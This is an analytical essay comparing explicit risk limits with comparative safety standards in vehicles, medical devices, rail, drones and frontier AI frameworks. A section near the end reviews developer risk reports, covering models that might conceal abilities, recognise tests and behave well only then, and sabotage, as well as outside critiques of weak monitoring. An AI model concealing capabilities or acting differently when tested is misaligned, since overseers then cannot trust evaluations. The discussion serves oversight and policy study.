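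The definition and the figure can also give different results. Suppose manually driven shuttles in a pedestrian area kill one person every 50 million hours, and a driverless shuttle would kill one every 20 million hours. The driverless shuttle's death rate would be half what the figure allows, but two and a half times that of the shuttles it replaces.

Britain compares automated vehicles with drivers who are better than average. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". Parliament chose a comparison, though this wording could have led to a numerical limit. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to write principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers must consult industry, road users and road safety groups, and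 the principles take effect only if both Houses of Parliament agree. The comparator, much like a legal limit on risk, is therefore set by someone other than the developer.

The difference between an average driver and a careful one can be large. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 10 million hours of driving, and that drunk, distracted and otherwise careless drivers account for 10 per cent of the hours and 40 per cent of the deaths. The remaining drivers then cause one death per 15 million hours. A vehicle that causes one death per 12 million hours is safer than the average driver but does not meet the British standard.

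The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) would require automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for three main reasons. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, collision records are unreliable in some police areas, and crash statistics become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

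It proposes assessing behaviour instead, such as whether the vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, using drivers good enough to begin training as driving examiners as the benchmark.

The weakest step in the Department for Transport's argument is its belief that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can infer a good deal from a person's half-hour test, because people who handle a busy junction well can usually also recognise a fallen cyclist. Software may handle the junction perfectly and fail to recognise the cyclist. A vehicle could therefore pass the behavioural tests even though its death rate is much higher than a careful driver's, and the department would find out only from the annual monitoring that the Act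 requires.

In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the careful and competent driver as the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. The department's summary of a later call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes further objections. Some respondents thought human drivers were too low a benchmark, since the public expects automated vehicles to be much safer, as trains and aircraft are. Others saw no practical way to compare automated vehicles with human drivers at scale, and proposed judging the engineering before release and comparing crash records afterwards.

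The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026, now UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), combine both kinds of test. Manufacturers have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and that it drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A proposed revision of the official guidance would let each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do, without treating any approach as better than another (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). This flexibility is useful because traffic differs between countries, but it lets the manufacturer influence the human standard its system is compared with. The British draft limits this freedom by requiring data on human drivers to come from comparable places and to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive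 and law-abiding.

American medical device law relies more heavily on comparison. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market (the predicate). Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA cleared the iLet insulin pump this way, without having to decide how often insulin pumps in general may cause dangerously low blood sugar.

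When a device has no predicate, the FDA has to judge its risks and benefits directly. The agency did this in 2019 for an earlier automatic insulin controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, and set requirements that later controllers of the type must meet. Those later controllers can rely on comparison partly because the FDA first judged Control-IQ directly.

### How European rail law chooses between arguments

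The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) has explicit rules for choosing between a comparison and a risk limit. It applies when a company makes a significant change to a railway, and offers three ways of showing that the risk from a hazard is acceptable:

| Principle | When the company can use it | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of practice | The code is widely recognised in the rail industry, or the independent assessor accepts it, and it is relevant to the hazard | It has applied the code correctly |
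| Comparison with a reference system | A similar system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval | The new system is at least as safe wherever it differs |
| Explicit risk estimation | Always, and it must use this principle if neither of the others covers the hazard | The estimated risk meets criteria that come from EU law or national rules |

The company chooses which risk acceptance principle to use, and the assessor may check the choice but not impose another. One project can use all three principles. For example, if a train has a controller that learns how hard to brake on slippery rails, the company could follow a code of practice for the wiring and compare the doors with those of a train already in service. Neither approach would cover the danger that the controller learns to brake too late, so the company would have to estimate that risk explicitly. The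 European Commission notes that explicit estimation is common for complex or innovative changes, and most adaptive systems fit that description.

The European Commission (2013) specifies in an annex that a reference system also needs similar functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions. The most important condition is that it would still qualify for approval. An old train that regulators tolerate only because replacing it would be expensive cannot justify a new train with the same risk. The comparison therefore depends partly on an absolute judgement, because someone has to decide whether the old system would be acceptable if proposed today.

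Countries and companies can adjust explicit criteria by comparing them with the existing level of safety. For electronic systems, the European Commission sets a target of at most one failure in a billion operating hours for failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, and one in 10 million hours for those with less severe results. A country can require a stricter target to maintain its existing level of safety. A company can use a less strict target for a particular hazard if it shows that safety will not fall below the existing level.

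The regulation also requires explicit estimates to be robust, so that minor changes in the assumptions don't lead to very different safety requirements. The drone's estimate for false activation would be hard to defend as robust, because a 5 per cent doubt about the turbulence model raised the expected rate elevenfold. If no robust estimate is possible and no reference system exists, the company has no sound basis for accepting the risk.

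### Two arguments about the same drone

The drone from the earlier examples shows how much the arguments can differ. Its regulator permits one fatal accident per million flight hours, and one loss of control in 20 is fatal. Suppose the conventional drone loses control in 50 per cent of the 100 damage cases that occur in a million flight hours. It also has 5 losses in undamaged flight and 8 from other causes, for a total of 5 + 50 + 8 = 63. An adaptive drone has another 2 losses from false activation. The table shows three versions of the adaptive drone.

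| Drone | Share of damage cases lost | Losses per million hours | Fatal accidents per million hours | Safer than the conventional drone | Within a limit of 1 | Within a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 50% | 63 | 3.15 | – | No | Yes |
| Adaptive, mediocre | 40% | 55 | 2.75 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adaptive, poor | 70% | 85 | 4.25 | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptive, good | 5% | 20 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

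The mediocre drone passes an overall comparison with the conventional drone but has nearly three times the permitted number of fatal accidents. Its false activations would also make it fail RC1 if the developers applied A1 strictly. The European rail rules would not allow the comparison, because a conventional drone with 3.15 fatal accidents per million hours would no longer qualify for approval and so could not serve as a reference system.

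With a limit of 10, the explicit criterion is the weaker test. The poor drone would pass, even though replacing the conventional drones with it would cause 1.1 more fatal accidents per million hours. A limit this lenient, on its own, allows developers to make an existing service more dangerous. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable might prevent this, because keeping the conventional drones is an obvious way to avoid the extra accidents.

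An explicit criterion is stricter than a comparison only when its limit is lower than the existing system's risk, so neither result shows that one kind of argument is always stricter. Regulators therefore need to know roughly how risky the existing system is before they choose between the two.

### How repeated comparison drifts

As with the insulin pump, small increases in risk add up if the regulator compares each update only with the one before. Suppose the drone's maker updates the controller monthly, and the regulator accepts any version whose loss rate is at most 3 per cent worse than that of the version before. If every update uses the full allowance, the rate after 24 updates is

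1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03 times the original

A drone that began at the limit of 20 losses per million hours would have about 41 after two years, even though every update had passed. Clinical trials have a similar problem, called biocreep, in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last and the final one may be no better than a placebo.

Not every update will be worse, and improvements may cancel out the deterioration. But developers have reasons to use the allowance, since a slightly less cautious controller may deliver parcels faster, and the regulator has little chance of noticing. It would need about 300 million flight hours with each version to have an even chance of detecting a 3 per cent increase from 20 losses per million hours at 95 per cent confidence. The fleet of 1,000 drones would take about 150 years to fly that many hours with one version.

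Comparing every version with the original solves most of this problem. If each may be at most 3 per cent worse than the first, the true rate can't exceed 20.6 losses per million hours, however many updates follow. Breaches are also easier to detect because they can accumulate before the test. About 390,000 hours with each of two versions, or ten weeks of flying for the fleet, would give an even chance of detecting a doubling of the loss rate. The maker should therefore fly the original version for that long before replacing it.

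The European Commission's railway rules guard against drift. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it has to include all safety-related changes to the same part of the system since the last full assessment. If the drone's regulator required a new assessment once the risk had risen by 10 per cent, the fourth update would trigger it, because four increases of 3 per cent compound to 12.6 per cent. This works only if the new assessment doesn't simply adopt the current drone as its reference. Otherwise the count starts again from a drone that is already 12.6 per cent riskier.

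The American chain of predicates has the same weakness. The FDA can clear a device as equivalent to one that was itself cleared as equivalent to an older one, and so on back to devices on sale before 1976, many of which reached patients without a safety review. The same question arises for general-purpose AI models when developers count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of models already available.

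A fixed baseline can become outdated. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65 per cent by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a standard based on the earlier period would permit almost three times the casualties of 2035. The regulator can avoid this by requiring new versions to match the original or the current system, whichever is safer. The regulator has to use well-established accident rates, because one lucky year without accidents could otherwise set a baseline that later versions can't meet.

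### When an explicit criterion is better

An explicit criterion is clearly better when the existing system's risk is intolerable, as the conventional drone shows, or when there is no true comparator. A company that starts delivering medicine by air to villages without deliveries could compare its drone with a van, a helicopter or no service at all, and each comparison gives a different answer. If vans would cause 0.5 fatal accidents making the deliveries a drone makes in a million hours, even the good drone would be twice as dangerous as the vans. But the company could point out that the drone is safer than a helicopter. A limit fixed by the regulator gives the company less room to choose its comparison.

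Developers of systems that adapt to emergencies often have no useful existing system to compare them with. If every conventional aircraft crashes after losing half a wing, a controller that saves one in a hundred is an improvement, but it may still be far too unreliable to justify flying over a town. The developers have to show how often people on the ground would die, and the conventional aircraft's record only helps them estimate how often such damage occurs.

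New hazards also favour an explicit criterion. An old system's accident record cannot include kinds of accident that only the new system can have. For example, an adaptive drone could keep the wrong flying rules after a mechanic replaces its wing. The conventional drone cannot fail this way, so comparing the two designs hazard by hazard would not prompt anyone to check for it. European rail law lets companies that use a reference system limit their search for hazards to the differences between the systems. This saves a lot of work when the difference is a train's new doors, but little when it is a controller that learns, because the search has to cover everything the controller might learn.

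A comparison of total crash rates would reflect new hazards only after they had caused crashes. It could also hide a change in the pattern of accidents. A hundred conventional drones might crash on different days for unrelated reasons, while a hundred drones that share what they learn might crash on the same afternoon. The yearly rates would be equal, but a regulator might reasonably tolerate the first pattern and refuse the second.

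Frequent updates are another reason to prefer an explicit criterion, because a limit of 20 losses per million hours stays the same when the controller changes. A fixed baseline has the same advantage. If the regulator publishes the baseline as a number and doesn't let later versions replace it, the baseline is almost an explicit criterion already. The remaining step is to judge whether that number is tolerable as well as familiar.

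### When comparison is better

Comparison is most useful when people cannot agree on a limit. The Law Commissions, the government's independent advisers on law reform, asked whether automated vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. A regulator in this position can at least prevent the new system from making matters worse, and postpone the harder question of how much risk is tolerable.

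A limit may also be too strict to test. Developers would need about 3 million flight hours without a fatal accident to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a drone meets the limit of one per million hours. They would need only about 950,000 to show that it has fewer than the conventional drone's 3.15 per million. The second test is shorter only because the conventional drone has a poor record. Showing that a new flight computer is as safe as one that fails once in a billion hours would still take 3 billion hours of testing.

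For very safe systems, comparison helps mainly when the new system differs from the old one in a few known ways. If an airline changes only the material of a cable, engineers can test the cable and rely on the aircraft's record for the rest. If the change is a learning controller, they can reasonably rely on that record for parts that learning cannot affect, such as the engine or the airframe, but the record of a system that did not learn provides little evidence about the controller itself.

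Comparison also needs a well-measured baseline. Suppose the conventional drones have flown a million hours and lost control 63 times. Allowing for chance, their true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 81 losses per million hours, so "at least as safe" could mean no more than 48 losses or no more than 81. After 100 million hours and 6,300 losses, the range would narrow to about 61 to 65.

Even a precise baseline can mislead if it covers different conditions from those in which the system operates. Suppose human drivers cause 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles nationally but only 0.6 on city streets, and a robotaxi that operates only in cities causes 0.8. Its death rate is 27 per cent lower than the national rate for human drivers, but 33 per cent higher than their rate on the same streets. The Department for Transport acknowledges that safety varies between types of road and that local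 data are often insufficient. The national baseline for road traffic is therefore one of the best measured, but the baseline is much weaker for the few districts where a new service usually begins.

### Using both

A regulator can require a system to meet an explicit limit and also to be at least as safe as the system it replaces. The drone's fatal accident rate must then not exceed the limit or the conventional drone's 3.15 per million hours, whichever is lower. With a limit of 1, the regulator would reject the mediocre drone. Even with a limit of 10, it would reject the poor one because of the comparison. Requiring both might exclude a system that is slightly more dangerous than an excellent predecessor but brings large benefits. The regulator could publicly exempt such a system from the comparison and state the reason, while still enforcing the explicit limit.

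Comparison can also supply evidence for an explicit-criterion argument. Two of the drone's four risk budgets, undamaged flight (5 losses) and other causes (8 losses), also apply to a conventional drone. If the conventional fleet has a long record that supports those figures, and back-to-back tests show that the adaptive drone behaves the same in those conditions, the developers can use that record as evidence for 13 of the 20 permitted losses. They then need new evidence only for the 2 losses from false activation and the 5 after wing damage.

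This is probably the best use of comparison for adaptive systems, because it reduces testing where the old and new systems are alike and keeps the absolute standard where adaptation makes them different. The developers have to express the comparison's results as rates, because they cannot add "as safe as before" to 7 losses per million hours. They also have to check that the controller's learning does not affect undamaged flight, or the 13 losses taken from the old record will no longer apply.

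The hardest case is a system that is better than the one in service but exceeds the limit. Refusing the mediocre drone while the conventional fleet continues to fly would result in 0.4 more fatal accidents per million hours than replacing the fleet with it. Accepting the drone without conditions would make its level of risk the accepted one, and a later developer could use the drone as the comparator. The regulator could instead let the operator replace old drones one for one, forbid any expansion to new routes, and set a date by which every drone has to meet the limit.

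## Risk criteria for general-purpose AI models

A regulator can forbid new routes for a mediocre drone because it knows what the drone is for and where it flies. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, doesn't know what the model will be used for or where. One person may use it to draft a letter, and another may ask it how to make a nerve agent. The model also changes. The developer retrains it every few months, customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and people who build products on it can connect it to new tools after its release.

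### A model without a fixed use

A safety case covers one application in one environment, so it suits a product built on a model better than the model itself. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the safety of the product downstream safety and that of the model upstream safety. Work on upstream safety asks whether a model could threaten society and whether people can control it, mostly without reference to a particular deployment. Habli and colleagues want a single argument that connects the two. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' records, for example, still has to deal with the risk of a wrong dose, even if the developer has shown that the model cannot help anybody build a weapon.

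An explicit-criterion argument works for the hospital much as it does for an insulin pump. The hospital can set a limit on dangerous errors per 100,000 summaries and count the errors. It can also use safe bounds, for example by giving the model no access to the prescribing system. The developer of the underlying model has fewer bounds to use, and it can't enforce any of them once it lets people download the model and run it themselves.

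A failure rate measured on ordinary requests also gives a regulator little information about deliberate misuse, because attackers search for a model's weaknesses in a way that storms do not search for a drone's. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one harmful request in 1,000. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, and can then publish the wording that worked.

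The amount of accidental harm depends on the scale of use, as it does for a fleet of taxis. If one conversation in 10 billion led to a serious accident and people held a billion conversations a day, there would be a serious accident every ten days on average.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced models because most begin when the developer is ready to release the model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test flights ended without a crash. They want developers to assess risk from before training until the model's retirement. Starting early matters for an explicit criterion because a developer who first estimates the risk after training has already spent the money on it, and has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable.

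### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most limits on these models concern what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate three kinds of limit:

| Threshold | What it limits | Use that Koessler and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computation used in training | A first filter for models that need a closer look |
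| Capability | What the model can do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen | The main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | A basis for setting the capability thresholds, and one consideration among several in decisions |

Under the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A risk threshold might instead limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a specified amount of damage from cybercrime.

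Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they are stated in terms of what society cares about, but developers cannot yet estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to set a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and rely mainly on tests of those capabilities.

In an invented example, ten novice groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen. Without AI, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 1,000 a year. The regulator sets the risk threshold for a model at an additional 1 in 1,000 a year. If all ten groups can use the model, it may at most double each group's chance, which sets the capability threshold. If safeguards keep nine of the groups from using the model, it may raise the tenth group's chance elevenfold, to 11 in 10,000, within the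 same risk threshold.

The example also shows how a capability threshold can allow too much risk. If the model makes the work look easier and 30 groups try instead of ten, each with a doubled chance, the total rises to 6 in 1,000. The model has then added five times the permitted risk, although it is no more capable than before. Koessler and colleagues think thresholds can also be too strict, because companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglect how likely this is.

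Later work has continued to focus on capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as the most common approach in developers' frameworks. It also says that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model exceeds a risk threshold. A limit such as "significant risk" would probably fail that test.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

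The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who follow it to write risk acceptance criteria, but it does not set a numerical threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is optional because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

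The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk, not to the products built on them. Developers who sign it must specify their criteria for each systemic risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and proceed only if it is. The criteria are normally measurable tiers that refer to the model's capabilities, and they must include at least one tier the model has not reached. Estimates of risk are optional.

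CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk they accept, but must do so in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Developers therefore set their own limits, but before they see the evidence.

Under the Code, developers run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, such as an increase in computation or access to new tools. They reassess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate. For their most capable models, they generally also have to update their report to the EU's AI Office every six months. A dangerous ability that a model gains through a new tool should therefore not go unexamined until the next annual review.

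A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates advanced models, includes a separate heading for this comparison in a template for frameworks based on the Code. The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, which limits the drift that repeated comparison can cause. However, the Code also accepts models that were on the market before its publication as reference models, much as American medical device law accepts old devices as predicates.

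### What the developers' frameworks limit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework describing which capabilities require stronger safeguards. None of these frameworks includes a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI comes closest to a numerical risk criterion. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its capabilities significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if they present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this framework at 0 per cent for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because OpenAI attaches no probabilities to the harms. Without them, "meaningful" could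 describe either a one in ten or a one in ten million chance of killing thousands of people.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels. One, as Habli and colleagues quote it, concerns a model that can significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats "compared to other means". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also relies on capability thresholds, which Anthropic changes as it learns more. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons both differ from those in its previous report, published in February. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the changes, but a limit is not external if the developer can rewrite it between two assessments.

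The phrase "compared to other means" introduces marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Using marginal risk to define a dangerous capability seems reasonable, since a model that only repeats what a library book explains adds little danger. A framework can also use marginal risk in an exception for competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce this and to remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception, on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

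Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk to total risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but warn that the baseline is often unclear. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1.0 per cent without AI, 1.4 per cent with existing models and 1.5 per cent once a new model is released. If the limit is an increase of 0.2 percentage points, the new model passes when the baseline includes existing models, because the increase is 0.1 points, but fails when the baseline excludes them, because the increase is 0.5 points. Five companies could also each release a model in the same month that adds 0.1 points, and all five would pass even though they added 0.5 points together.

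Koessler and colleagues also see a danger in counting models that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then use the others' expected recklessness to justify its own. A regulator could prevent this by fixing a baseline without AI, or by setting one limit for the whole industry and dividing it into risk budgets. Dividing the limit is fairer to newcomers only if the regulator reserves part of it for them.

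### Safety case patterns for models that change

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and proposed four reusable patterns of argument. One of them starts from the fact that testers keep discovering new risks. The other three correspond to a risk limit, a comparison and a changing system:

| Pattern | Top claim | Main support |
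|---|---|---|
| Threshold-comparator | The system meets a defined set of thresholds in a stated context | Measurements for each threshold, and a rule for combining them that the developers declare in advance |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | The system is at least as safe as a stated comparator | Tests of consistency and capability, and contests in which people or other AI systems probe it |
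| Continuous evolution | The system remains acceptably safe after an update | Control of changes, comparison with the previous version, and indicators that stay within bounds set beforehand |

The threshold pattern allows for limits that conflict or overlap, such as one on computation and another on the probability of harm. As with the military risk tables, developers have to choose how to combine them before they see the results.

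Lee and colleagues applied the comparative pattern to a pilot system for judging bids for government contracts. Normally two officials score each bid independently and then reconcile their differences. In the pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so Lee and colleagues measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent on 200 synthetic bids. Two humans were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, and a human and the AI 2.8 per cent, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also report with 95 per cent confidence that the rate for the human and the AI was below an acceptance threshold of 5 per cent.

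The case is clear enough to check, but it has problems. One is that it uses the 5 per cent figure in two ways. In the general pattern, 5 per cent is the largest permitted difference from the comparator, so a human with the AI could be inconsistent 8 per cent of the time and still pass. In the results, it is the limit on the inconsistency rate itself, so any rate above 5 per cent would fail.

The sample is also small. If each bid counted as either consistent or inconsistent, 2.8 per cent of 200 would be between five and six bids, and the difference between the pairs would be less than half a bid. Five inconsistent bids would give 94 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 5 per cent, and six would give 88 per cent. Lee and colleagues instead resampled the data, and may have had several scores for each bid, which could explain their higher figure.

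A more basic objection is that the model and the official can agree and both be wrong. If both favour well-written bids from large firms, their scores will be very consistent but unfair to everyone else. Lee and colleagues recommend further evidence, including expert review, and a limit on unfair outcomes would address the harm more directly.

The tender system would need the continuous-evolution pattern as soon as OpenAI changed GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues note that companies building on somebody else's model often cannot control its updates, so the 200 results might describe a model no longer in use. Their pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation" after an update. With 200 bids for each version, a standard test would detect a doubling of inconsistency from 3 to 6 per cent only about two times in five. The bounds set beforehand are therefore more useful protection, provided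 they stay fixed across updates.

### Putting numbers on catastrophic risks

There are too few cases of catastrophic misuse to estimate its frequency by counting, so published estimates rely on expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed safeguards on the models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

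These figures are large by the standards of other industries. Regulators' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Those limits mostly cover a single site or activity, while the experts considered the whole world. A limit on the total risk would still be of little use, because the experts' baseline of 0.3 per cent would probably exceed it even without any contribution from AI models.

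A limit on added risk could still separate the cases. Without safeguards, the models add 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 deaths a year on average. With safeguards and screening, they add 0.1 points, or at least 100 deaths a year on average. A regulator could hardly overlook that difference, but would have to decide whether AI's benefits justify the smaller risk.

Such numbers may be unreliable. Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests suggested that one model already had. A median also does not show how much the experts disagreed, and nobody can check their answers against a record of past epidemics of this kind.

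Breaking a risk into stages makes the judgements easier to examine. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about the stages of a biological attack, namely ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If an attacker has to succeed at all five, and an assessor gives each stage a 30 per cent chance, the attack has a 0.24 per cent chance of success. With 40 per cent at each stage the result is 1.0 per cent, and with 50 per cent it is 3.1 per cent. Assessors who differ modestly about each stage can therefore differ thirteenfold about the whole attack. However, they can see which stages they disagree about, and an experiment on one of them may reduce the disagreement.

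### A low-risk claim under outside review

Anthropic states its conclusions about catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. Its August report, which covers models up to 15 July 2026, rates the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. The company says the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating, which shows how hard it is to tell the two ratings apart without a number.

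The argument has the structure of a safety case. Its claims include these:

| Subject | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities that they conceal | Unlikely |
| A model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The analysis of possible threats is good enough | Yes |

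The last claim corresponds to the premise that the drone's developers had identified the hazards completely enough. No claim corresponds to the premise that the sum of the risks is within a stated limit, because there is no such limit. Readers could also infer different levels of risk from the same words. If "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent and every unmitigated case ends in catastrophe, the risk is 0.4 per cent when "very unlikely" means 1 per cent, and 2 per cent when it means 5 per cent.

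The claim about unnoticed misalignment also depends on combining four arguments, which Anthropic draws from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them might undermine several arguments at once, and Anthropic lists unexpectedly common awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

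Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

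The review therefore accepts the conclusion because the models have limited capability, which is not the reason a regulator would want. It is a good reason to accept July's models, but it weakens with each more capable version. Good safeguards and reliable tests might have carried over to the next model, but the reviewers found the safeguards and tests lacking.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This arrangement is better than no review, but it would look odd for an aircraft manufacturer to have a veto over its inspector's findings.

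METR's other reviews also assess the conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that two models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic meant the argument to apply also to future models within a stated scope. This idea resembles safe bounds and works only if the scope excludes every change that could matter. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

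By November 2026 the disagreement extended to a capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A well-informed outside evaluator and the developer could still reasonably differ over when the models had crossed this threshold, even though a capability threshold is supposed to be easier to judge than a risk.

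### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit that everyone can measure would avoid such disputes. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, be used to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) summarises the idea as developers adopting common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not crossing a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone.

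A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its loss over N tokens is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. A better model might have a perplexity of 6, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens instead of eight.

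Perplexity has some appeal as a criterion because a developer can calculate it from a fixed set of texts, and because it reflects improvements in training methods that a limit on computation would miss. But two models can have different perplexities just because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, though the models' training data would still affect the comparison.

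The more serious problem is that the measure applies only to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of the progress in between, including the arrival of models that reason step by step.

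Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this gap for models that anyone can download. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, the score rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open models, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. By this estimate, a dangerous capability one year away at the normal pace would be about 1.9 years away under a perplexity cap, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov questions how well the result transfers to the leading closed models, especially if a cap led developers to focus entirely on other methods.

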